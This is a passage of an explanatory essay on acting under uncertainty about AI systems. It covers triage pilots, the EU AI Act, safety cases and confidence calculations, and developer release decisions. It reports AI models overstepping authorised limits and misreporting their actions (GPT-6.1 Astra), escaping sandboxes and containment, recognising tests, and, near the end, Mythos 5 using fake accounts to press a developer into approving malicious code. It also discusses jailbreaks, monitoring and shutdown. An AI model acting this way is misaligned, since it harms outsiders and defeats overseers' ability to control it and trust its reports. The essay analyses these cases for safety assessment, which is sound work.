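0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8.

The hospital would need to be two-thirds confident before deploying it. But suppose a pilot would cost 1 unit and settle whether the system works. If it does, the hospital deploys it and gains 10. If it doesn't, the hospital stops and loses nothing more. Running the pilot is then worth

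0.4 × 10 − 1 = +3.

The hospital is equally doubtful about the system in both calculations, but the pilot, like the software team's twenty trial tasks, can change what the hospital decides. Someone testing the ice on a lake can't arrange to fall only partway in, as Jeffrey observed, but she can start near the shore.

Real pilots seldom give a conclusive answer. If this one gave the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the system worked, it would be worth 1.4. At 80% it would be worth −0.2, because the hospital would too often deploy a bad system that had happened to pass. The pilot needs to be right at least 81% of the time to be worth running.

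Rare disasters are especially hard to detect in a pilot. A system that caused one extra death for every 2,000 patients would have about a 61% chance of causing none in a pilot with 1,000 patients, but it would cause ten extra deaths a year in a hospital that treats 20,000 patients annually. The pilot is also useless if the hospital will deploy the system whatever the result, as it may be tempted to do after signing a long contract and moving the nurses to other wards.

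It matters who bears the pilot's 1-unit loss. Suppose the gains and losses cover a year in which the hospital sees 20,000 patients, and the pilot includes 1,000 of them. If the system's effects are spread evenly across patients, those 1,000 bear 5% of the expected loss from full deployment, or 0.4 units. The other 0.6 might be staff time, which the hospital pays for. The pilot mainly benefits later patients and the hospital.

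A pilot puts fewer patients at risk than full deployment does, but each patient in it faces the same risk unless the hospital adds safeguards. The hospital estimates that each of the 1,000 would on average do better with a nurse. If other experts agreed, there would be no equipoise, although the pilot would still be worth +3 overall. So a positive total isn't enough to justify the pilot. The hospital should first reduce the risk until the patients taking part can expect to do about as well as they would otherwise.

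The hospital could start by running the system alongside the nurses, recording its rankings of patients but not using them. Patients would then face no extra danger from its mistakes, and the hospital would bear nearly all of the cost. This wouldn't show how nurses behave once they depend on the system, so a second stage might let it rank patients while a nurse checks each one it ranks as minor. If the nurses caught too few mistakes, the hospital could stop there.

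### What deployers owe the people affected

The hospital should be open about its doubts. When its managers plan next month's rota, they may accept that the system will work, but a patient who reads on a poster that the system is safe will think the hospital believes it. A more honest poster would say that the hospital doesn't yet know whether the system ranks patients as safely as nurses do, and is trying to find out. *agent-risk* recommends that claims about risk identify the people affected, what counts as a loss, the evidence and how uncertain it is. A bare figure can mislead even when experts have calculated it carefully. Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for people outside the field, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk.

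Patients also need a way to refuse the system and see a nurse without being sent to the back of the queue. In triage, refusing can't remove all of the risk, since a patient assessed by a nurse may still wait behind someone the system ranked too high. Some patients can't refuse because they arrive unconscious or otherwise can't answer, so during a pilot the hospital could let nurses assess them instead. When people can't refuse at all, the deployer needs stronger evidence, because it can't use their agreement to justify the risk.

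Some people will be harmed anyway, and the deployer owes them redress. Endörfer suggests that compensation can be part of what justifies imposing a risk. Banning every beneficial activity that sometimes hurts people would give up very large benefits, so requiring compensation is a likely compromise. But money can't make up for every loss. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk a harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. This is a strong reason for caution when a mistake could kill someone, but a rule without exceptions would seem to forbid ambulances from driving fast.

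Sometimes nobody can even tell who the victims are. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to 5 of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a cancer that almost nobody else gets, so the victims are easy to identify. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%. Researchers can detect the increase, but they can't tell which of the roughly 15 patients would have developed it anyway. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, and the increase is too small to distinguish from chance.

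The victims of a triage system would often be like those of the second or third chemical. Some patients die in waiting rooms whoever does the ranking, and a family could rarely prove that a nurse would have acted sooner. If the hospital compensates only families with proof, it may pay almost nobody. It could instead pay whenever a patient suffers serious harm after the system ranks her case as minor, without asking what would have happened otherwise. Some families would then receive money for deaths the system didn't cause, but that seems less unjust than refusing to pay families for deaths it did cause.

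### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall (European Commission, *Article 9*, with amendments up to July 2026). Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. They must then control the risks they can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must also test the system before release against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard after seeing the results.

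The article doesn't define "acceptable", so someone has to make a moral judgment to apply it, as Rudner would have noticed. The provider, which profits from the system, makes that judgment first. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called the approach in the European Commission's original draft unworkable. It argued for considering reasonableness and comparing costs and benefits, with guidance from regulators and more involvement by the people affected. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the test using ALARP, so that a provider would at least know when it may stop adding precautions.

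A provider can't foresee every risk in every hospital. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act divides the work according to each party's power to manage the risk, so the deployer assesses the risks that arise from the particular context, including any special vulnerabilities of the people there. For example, a hospital knows that a tenth of its patients speak the local language badly, which the triage system's provider may not know.

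Article 9 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover. The infusion pumps would probably come under the later date. The regulation also allows more developers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, subject to safeguards. It confirms that a provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date may generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change.

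## Safety cases and the doubt that remains

A provider that judges a system's remaining risk acceptable usually has to persuade someone else, such as a regulator, a customer or its own chief executive. In nuclear power and other dangerous industries, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too. Almost all of them leave some doubt, and someone has to decide whether to go ahead anyway.

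### Claim, argument and evidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case for the claim that deploying an AI model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim is too broad to test directly, so the case divides it in two. One part is that the model wouldn't give attackers useful help with conventional attacks, and the other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Safety case writers keep dividing claims this way until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it.

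New kinds of attack are awkward because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The example therefore relies on the developer noticing such attacks and switching the model off. It includes the claim that this would take at most seven days, which rests on three narrower claims:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of the detection.
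- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

Each of these has its own evidence. For example, a successful test of the emergency procedure supports the claim about taking the model offline. One, five and one make seven, but only if each step begins as soon as the last one ends. The argument includes this condition as a separate "side-claim", so that a reviewer can see it and question it. (Barrett and colleagues invented these details to illustrate the method.)

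### The probability in the claim and the confidence in the argument

A safety case can involve two different probabilities. Suppose the developer defines acceptable risk as at most a 1% chance that the model will contribute to an attack costing over $1 billion in the next year. That 1% is part of the claim. The second probability is how likely the developer's argument for the claim is to be right.

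Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun, and her predictions of sun have come true 19 times out of 20. That 95% measures how good her forecasts are, and she could have the same record if she forecast a 30% chance of rain instead.

An executive needs both numbers. Say that the developer is 95% confident in its argument, and that the chance of a billion-dollar attack would be 20% if the argument were wrong. The overall chance could then be as high as

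0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%,

and slightly more than half of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Hansson made a similar point about expert estimates of risk in general.

A developer can often be more confident in a weaker claim. It might be only 50% confident that its model poses no cyber risk at all, but 95% confident that the chance of a billion-dollar attack is below 1%. If a decision depends on how likely a failure is, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends making that probability part of the claim being argued for.

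### Defeaters

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and assessing safety cases. It asks people to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Barrett and colleagues describe three types, all of which could affect the cyber case:

- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false. Attackers have sometimes kept new kinds of attack hidden for weeks, which counts against the claim that monitoring would detect them all within a day.
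- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence itself. The test of the emergency procedure would be poor evidence if the staff who ran it had also written the report on how well it went.
- An *undercutting* defeater leaves the evidence alone but challenges what people infer from it. The test may show that staff can take the model offline in a day, but not that executives would let them while customers were paying for it.

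An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every claim that depends on that claim, unsupported, up to the top of the case. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the problem as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished case to be *indefeasible*, meaning its writers are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

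Developers are poorly placed to find defeaters in their own safety cases, since they usually want to release the system. Barrett and colleagues recommend having outsiders look for flaws, and compare the two sides to defence and prosecution lawyers whose biases roughly cancel out. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. But a court also has a neutral judge, and an executive who works for the developer can hardly be neutral when judging its safety case.

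Counting resolved defeaters is an unreliable way to measure confidence in a safety case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score of this kind, in which a team that has resolved 18 of its 20 defeaters writes 18|20. The score is the same whether the other two are trivial or fatal. It can also make a careful team look worse than a lazy one that found five defeaters and resolved them all.

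### Kinds of residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby divide residual doubts into three kinds, which Barrett and colleagues summarise. The AI examples here are new:

- *Deductiveness doubt* is about whether the narrower claims really guarantee the broader one. The cyber case covers conventional attacks and new ones, but a reviewer might wonder whether either part covers a familiar attack on a thousand times the usual scale.
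- *Evidential doubt* is about the quality of the evidence, and particularly about small flaws that affect many items at once. If one program grades all of a model's tests and occasionally records a successful attack as a failure, every result is a little less reliable.
- *Interior doubt* is about steps that are logically valid but may not hold in practice. The seven-day sum is correct, but staff might spend a weekend arguing about whether an attack is really new.

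Barrett and colleagues tentatively add *contextual doubt*, which concerns things outside the developer's control. For example, criminals might acquire other tools next year that make a previously harmless model useful to them.

Bloomfield and Rushby require a developer to consider, for each doubt it calls "residual," how likely it is to be wrong about the doubt and how bad the worst result would be. The developer has to remove or reduce any doubt that poses a risk above the threshold for concern. Smaller doubts can remain if their combined risk is low enough. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be tolerable when a hundred would not be. In *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby add that people should make these judgments consciously and record them in the case.

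Barrett and colleagues found this hard to do for the cyber case. Before accepting a doubt about whether monitoring would detect a new kind of attack in time, the developer has to estimate how much damage the attack could do before anyone noticed. But the developer chose to rely on monitoring because it couldn't foresee such attacks. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, which would limit the damage from attacks that nobody predicted.

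### How small doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer could be in the seven-day claim. This fragment of the case has seven components: the evidence for each of the three steps, a side-claim for each piece of evidence, and the side-claim that there are no delays between steps. For illustration, they gave the components confidences of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these together gives

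0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

A more cautious method is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100%. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so this method doesn't guarantee any confidence.

They then asked what it would take to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim. If all seven components are equally certain, each needs a confidence of about 99.3%, whichever method the developer uses:

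- Multiplying the confidences gives 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952.
- Adding the doubts gives 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%, which leaves 95.1%.

Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult to achieve. One component depends on whether executives would really switch off a profitable model, and it is hard to see what could make anyone 99.3% sure of that. A full safety case also has many more components than this fragment, and the same 99.3% then supports much less:

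| Components, each 99.3% certain | Confidence by multiplying | Confidence by adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 87% | 86% |
| 50 | 70% | 65% |
| 100 | 50% | 30% |

Both methods assume *conjunction*, meaning that the claim holds only if every component does. Multiplying the confidences also assumes *independence*, meaning that the failure of one component doesn't make another more or less likely to fail. Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume independence, but adding the doubts gives a safe minimum however the components are related.

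Assuming that the components are independent can make a safety case look weaker than it is. If one overworked team handles the monitoring, the updates and the shutdown, these steps may tend to fail together. If all seven components held or failed together, 95% confidence in each would give 95% confidence in the whole case, compared with about 70% if they were independent.

The same issue arises for the software team and its agent. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) estimates confidence in an agent's work by dividing a claim such as "the agent fixed the bug" into parts, such as that the reported bug is gone and that the agent introduced no new ones. If the team is 90% confident in each part, multiplying gives 81% confidence in the whole claim. But both parts are more likely to be true if the agent understands the code, so the true figure may be higher.

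### Separate lines of argument

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that multiplying confidences can make a thorough case score worse than a sketchy one, because removing part of an argument raises the calculated confidence. They no longer recommend either method for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they choose the calculation according to how the narrower claims support the broader one.

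Confidence increases most when separate lines of argument support the same claim. In one example, testing makes engineers 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and analyzing the code without running it makes them 90% confident. If the two methods miss different problems, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, and the combined confidence is 99.5%.

The cyber case could use this approach for monitoring. Barrett and colleagues mention two sources of information about new attacks: criminals' chat groups and reports shared by companies' security teams. If each had an 80% chance of revealing an attack, and they missed attacks independently, together they would have a 96% chance. But an attacker careful enough to avoid one might well avoid the other.

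Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by multiplying the result by their confidence that the two lines are diverse enough. If that is 90%, the combined confidence falls from 99.5% to 89.5%, which is below the 95% from testing alone. This seems too low if the only worry is that the methods overlap, because even a completely redundant analysis would leave the 95% from testing intact. A fairer figure would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

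Separate lines of argument can strengthen individual steps in the seven-day claim, but all the steps still have to work, because good monitoring can't make up for a shutdown that never happens. Bloomfield and Rushby say their older calculations are still suitable for this fragment. In other cases it may be less clear how the parts fit together. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that experts usually have to judge whether a claim needs all of its supports or only one, and how far the supports depend on each other.

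### What clean tests can support

A developer might hope to avoid these difficulties by testing the system until nobody could reasonably doubt it. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is close to *e*^(−*pn*), which is about 5% when *pn* = 3. So if a system has no failures in *n* trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly

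3/*n*.

With the 300 successes in a row that the software team needed, the limit is 1%, and with 3,000 clean trials it is 0.1%.

A failure rate of 0.1% may not be good enough for a popular system. If people used it a million times a day, it would fail 1,000 times a day. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, the developer would need three million trials without a failure.

Testing alone cannot show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that airliners must fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours, and testing for that long would take around 115,000 years. Engineers can certify aircraft because they already have good reasons, such as knowledge of the design, to think critical faults are very unlikely. If they are 95% confident before testing that there are none, *n* hours without a failure can support a prediction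 of about 10*n* more. Without that prior confidence, the same test gives only about even odds of another *n* hours without a failure.

AI developers usually have much less of this background knowledge. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out that typically no formal theory guarantees how a modern machine-learning model will behave.

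The 3/*n* rule also works only if the trials are like a random sample of real use. Suppose 10% of real requests are in languages that the testers left out, and the system fails on 5% of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the limit suggested by 3,000 trials without a failure, and more trials in the tested languages would not reveal these failures. Similarly, if the 3,000 trials are 30 tasks, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more information than 30 trials, for which the limit is about 10%.

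Even a perfect sample of ordinary requests would be misleading evidence for a claim about misuse, because attackers search for the rare request that works and then use it repeatedly. Some models also recognize likely tests and may behave differently during them. And the system may change after the tests, for instance when the developer gives it new tools. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, warns against assuming that evidence about one configuration still holds after a material change.

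In a safety case, the claim that the tests resemble real use would be a side-claim, like the claim that there are no delays between steps. If the developer is only 80% confident that the tests resemble real use, 100,000 more trials of the same kind without a failure can't raise confidence in this line of argument above 80%. The developer would do better to spend the money making the tests more realistic.

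### The review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals that DeepMind didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the case and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for being unusually open about its structure and some of the doubts that could undermine it, but they found important gaps.

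DeepMind had called its own defeaters important but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable. But DeepMind had not estimated those risks or explained why they were acceptable, and the reviewers concluded that they were unacceptable while the defeaters remained unmitigated.

DeepMind also did not estimate how confident it was in the top claim or analyze how confident it needed to be. The reviewers recommend that a developer at least identify what it thinks are the weakest parts of its case. They did not estimate overall confidence themselves, because a confidence figure means little for an argument that isn't yet sound.

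The reviewers also found other defeaters. DeepMind's argument relied partly on the claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. The incident shows that ordinary checks can let through a single change that does enormous damage, but because it was an accident, it doesn't show that a saboteur could have done the same on purpose.

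The review judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for supporting a deployment decision, though it was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case that way or had written it only as research. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped create. On their web page about the method, *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby note that DeepMind's case doesn't follow any specific method, so it is unsurprising that it broke some of Assurance 2.0's format rules. The missing assessment of the remaining risks is more serious, since a decision-maker would need it whatever method the developer used. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

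### Is a number better than none?

Many safety engineers wouldn't want DeepMind to add a percentage. Barrett and colleagues report that of 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce complicated evidence to a single number. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and got implausible results from every one by changing the inventors' own examples.

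Barrett and colleagues unintentionally provide an example of false precision. To make estimates easier to reproduce, they had 50 copies of an AI model play experts such as economists and policy analysts, and averaged their answers over several rounds. The average estimate of the chance that developers would have an incentive not to shut a system down was 67%, give or take 6 points. The narrow range shows that the procedure gives similar answers each time, but 67% could still be wrong because copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes. The procedure did well on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, but those questions weren't about safety cases.

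Verbal estimates of risk can mislead people too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant. Their example of numbers misleading people is the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical estimates of risk although engineers were seriously worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

The best argument for putting numbers on confidence is that doing so exposes weak steps. With Barrett and colleagues' illustrative figures, raising confidence in the evidence for monitoring from 60% to 85% would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%. Raising confidence in the evidence for the shutdown from 80% to 90% would raise it only to 20%. The developer should probably improve the monitoring first, even if the figures are fairly inaccurate. The reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly found that weighing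 the evidence forced them to examine it from different angles, but they published no point estimates because the judgments were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

This suggests using the numbers to compare parts of a case and treating the total with suspicion. A rough total can still settle some decisions, as the team's range of probabilities sometimes did. An executive who needs 95% confidence would make the same decision at 17% or 25%. But if reasonable figures range from 93% to 97%, reporting only "95.2%" would hide how close the decision is.

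### Does the person who signs believe the claim?

At the end of an assessment, an evaluator may sign what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement. In Barrett and colleagues' version, the evaluator judges that the system satisfies the top claim, explains why she believes her judgment is sound, and confirms that she has actively explored doubts. Signing it therefore requires belief. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, likewise says that people can't fully know that a system is safe and can at best have a well-justified belief that it is.

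The executive who approves the deployment has a different job, which is to decide what to do. She could accept the top claim without believing it. Kapusta and colleagues distinguish the two attitudes. They call a system "assured" when the relevant people have sufficient confidence in its top claim *and* have accepted the case for it. By that definition, acceptance can't make up for a lack of confidence.

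Assurance 2.0 involves some acceptance. When Bloomfield and Rushby assess whether an argument is sound, they ignore its residual doubts, assuming that their consequences are insignificant. An evaluator who does this still has the doubts but leaves them out of one piece of reasoning, much as the manager leaves out the agent's 60% failure rate when she books the test server. But the evaluator has to justify that assumption separately.

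The wording of the claim also affects what the executive would have to believe. She may well doubt the prediction that "this model will not contribute to a serious attack." But she can think an attack is possible and still believe that "this model does not pose unacceptable risk," because that is a judgment about whether the chance of an attack is low enough. Jane can likewise believe that rain is likely enough to justify an umbrella without believing that it will rain. The claim about risk is therefore easier to believe, but only if someone has said how much risk is acceptable.

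Suppose she is only 70% confident even of that. She may still have practical reasons to accept the claim, such as a competitor's launch next month. Those reasons don't make the model safer, and the people at risk don't share in the profits. Like the hospital with its triage system, she owes it to them to say how confident she is, which doubts she is accepting and why she wants to go ahead despite them.

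## Releasing, restricting or withholding a model under doubt

Besides approving or rejecting a safety case, an executive can release the model with extra safeguards or withhold it from users until it improves. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI publicly explained several such decisions in 2025 and 2026. Readers can use these explanations to distinguish what each company believed about its model from what it only assumed for planning.

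### Extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it could give significant help to people with a basic scientific education who wanted to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that can do this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied them to Claude Opus 4 even though the model might not have needed them.

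Anthropic had some evidence that Opus 4 could be dangerous. The model did clearly better than an earlier one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on test tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from anything they had tested before. But stand-in tasks don't directly show what an attacker could achieve, and Anthropic noted that a model takes longer to assess as it gets closer to a threshold. The company acted as though Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, without deciding whether it had.

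This is acceptance in Bratman's sense, since Anthropic planned its safeguards as if Opus 4 had passed the threshold, without believing that it had. It had decided to prepare the protections early for practical reasons, which were not evidence about what Opus 4 could do. It wanted them ready before a model required them, and it expected to improve them through use.

Under an ordinary burden of proof, a developer adds protections once someone has shown that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a reversed burden, under which stronger protections apply if a model reaches the threshold or if Anthropic has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below. Suppose that showing something takes 95% confidence, and that the developer's credence that its model has crossed the threshold is 30%. The ordinary rule would not require protections, but the reversed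 rule would, because the developer is only 70% confident that the model is safely below the threshold. The two rules give different results whenever the credence is between 5% and 95%, and inconclusive tests usually leave it in that range.

The break-even formula supports the reversal. Suppose the protections cost £10 million, including the cost of wrongly blocking legitimate requests, and would prevent £1 billion of expected harm if the model were past the threshold. They are then worth having if the chance that the model is past the threshold is above 1%. The reversal also removes an incentive to test slowly. Under the ordinary rule, a company can release its model unprotected until its tests are finished, whereas under the reversed rule it pays for the protections until then. A company could still try to avoid the cost by being lenient about what counts as "sufficiently far" below the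 threshold.

Once Anthropic had decided to treat Opus 4 as dangerous, its doubts about the safeguards became more important than its doubts about the model. The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to resist universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a system's defences. Testers had found a small number of potentially effective ones, and Anthropic had worked out fixes. The company conceded that its first version would almost certainly not be perfect, but said it *believed* that its measures were robust to persistent attempts at misuse, as its policy required. Similarly, the software team could doubt its agent as long as it trusted the check.

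Anthropic said it might return to its older protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also had to determine that the model didn't need the next level up, ASL-4, and did. Otherwise, the same reasoning would presumably have required it to apply ASL-4 protections or withhold the model. OpenAI took a comparable precaution later that year. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that the company began planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a "high" risk, while strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work.

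### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October as part of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised, or on how it reported its work to them (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it described its own actions inaccurately. Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

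Anthropic had suspended judgment about Opus 4, but OpenAI believed that Astra fell short of the company's standard, because testers had watched it do so. OpenAI could not have known how much harm these failures would do in everyday use, but it didn't need to know, because it treated the standard as settled for this decision.

A developer that simply added up gains and losses might have decided differently. Jain said that there is always a trade-off in safety. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Astra had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. In principle, a big enough improvement could outweigh some overstepping and misreporting, but OpenAI decided that this one was not enough.

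The software team's figures suggest why a developer might be wary of the exchange. With an agent that succeeds 40% of the time and a check that misses 2% of failures, the team spends 3.58 hours per task on average, compared with 4 hours by hand. Now suppose a new version succeeds 50% of the time but describes its work so misleadingly that the check misses 10% of failures. The average becomes

0.75 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40) = 4.55 hours.

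The new agent is more capable, but the team would do better to write the code by hand than to use it. When an agent gives up on a hard task, the team can at least see that it failed.

A version that met the standard would have changed the outcome, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. In this case the delay seems to have lasted only weeks.

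Developers can't easily tell when they have wrongly withheld a model. If OpenAI releases a bad model, incidents will probably expose the mistake, but if it shelves a model that would have served people well, neither it nor those people may ever find out. A developer that learns only from its bad releases could therefore become too strict over time, although commercial pressure works in the other direction.

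Withholding a model also protects only the people who would have encountered it after release. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases, but unreleased models can do damage too. According to Free Press Journal, two OpenAI models escaped containment during the summer and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. A test that affects outsiders is already a deployment, so a developer needs to weigh its doubts before testing as well as before release.

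### The low-risk rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

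The rating builds on a longer argument about misalignment, which is a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August about earlier models, divides the argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. A third is that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These degrees of confidence show that Anthropic relies far more on the misalignment being absent than on catching it.

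For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described only what had changed since the earlier assessment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the new model was better at acting covertly, which weakened the support for several claims. Anthropic kept its conclusions because it thought the remaining evidence was enough to support them. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the low rating but worries that a developer that looks at one change at a time can dismiss each as minor. If confidence in an argument drops two points with every release, it falls from 97% to 77% after ten releases.

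The test results were encouraging. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security.

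### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 may have behaved well because it has better dispositions, or because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, and said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that a pre-release version considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic's own, narrower measure is whether awareness of a test shaped a choice the model made. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored the transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored above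 the cut-off, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The AISI and Anthropic figures are compatible because a model can wonder about a test without acting on the thought.

Some invented numbers show what this does to the evidence. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% credence that its model is bad, in the sense that it would misuse its access whenever it thought nobody was testing it. A good model always passes the tests. A bad model passes 10% of the time if it doesn't recognise them, and always passes if it does. The developer runs the tests, and the model passes:

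| Chance that a bad model recognises the tests | Developer's credence that the model is bad, after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 96% | nearly 10% |

A pass is very reassuring if a bad model can't recognise the tests, but it barely changes the developer's view if a bad model nearly always can. However good the model is at spotting tests, a pass never raises the credence that it is bad above 10%. The model's suspicion that it is being tested is also only weak evidence against it, because a well-behaved model that is good at noticing artificial situations would be suspicious too. A developer with other grounds for confidence can therefore keep them, but running more tests that the model recognises won't add much.

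A model's suspicion that it is being tested also shrinks the usable sample. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,800 trials without a failure would let a developer say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.17%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of those trials and the developer disregarded them, only 72 would remain, and the limit would rise to about 4%.

An incident in the summer of 2026 suggests that suspicion can make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. AISI had asked the earlier model, Mythos 5, to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and had left its internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)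 describes one case in which it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

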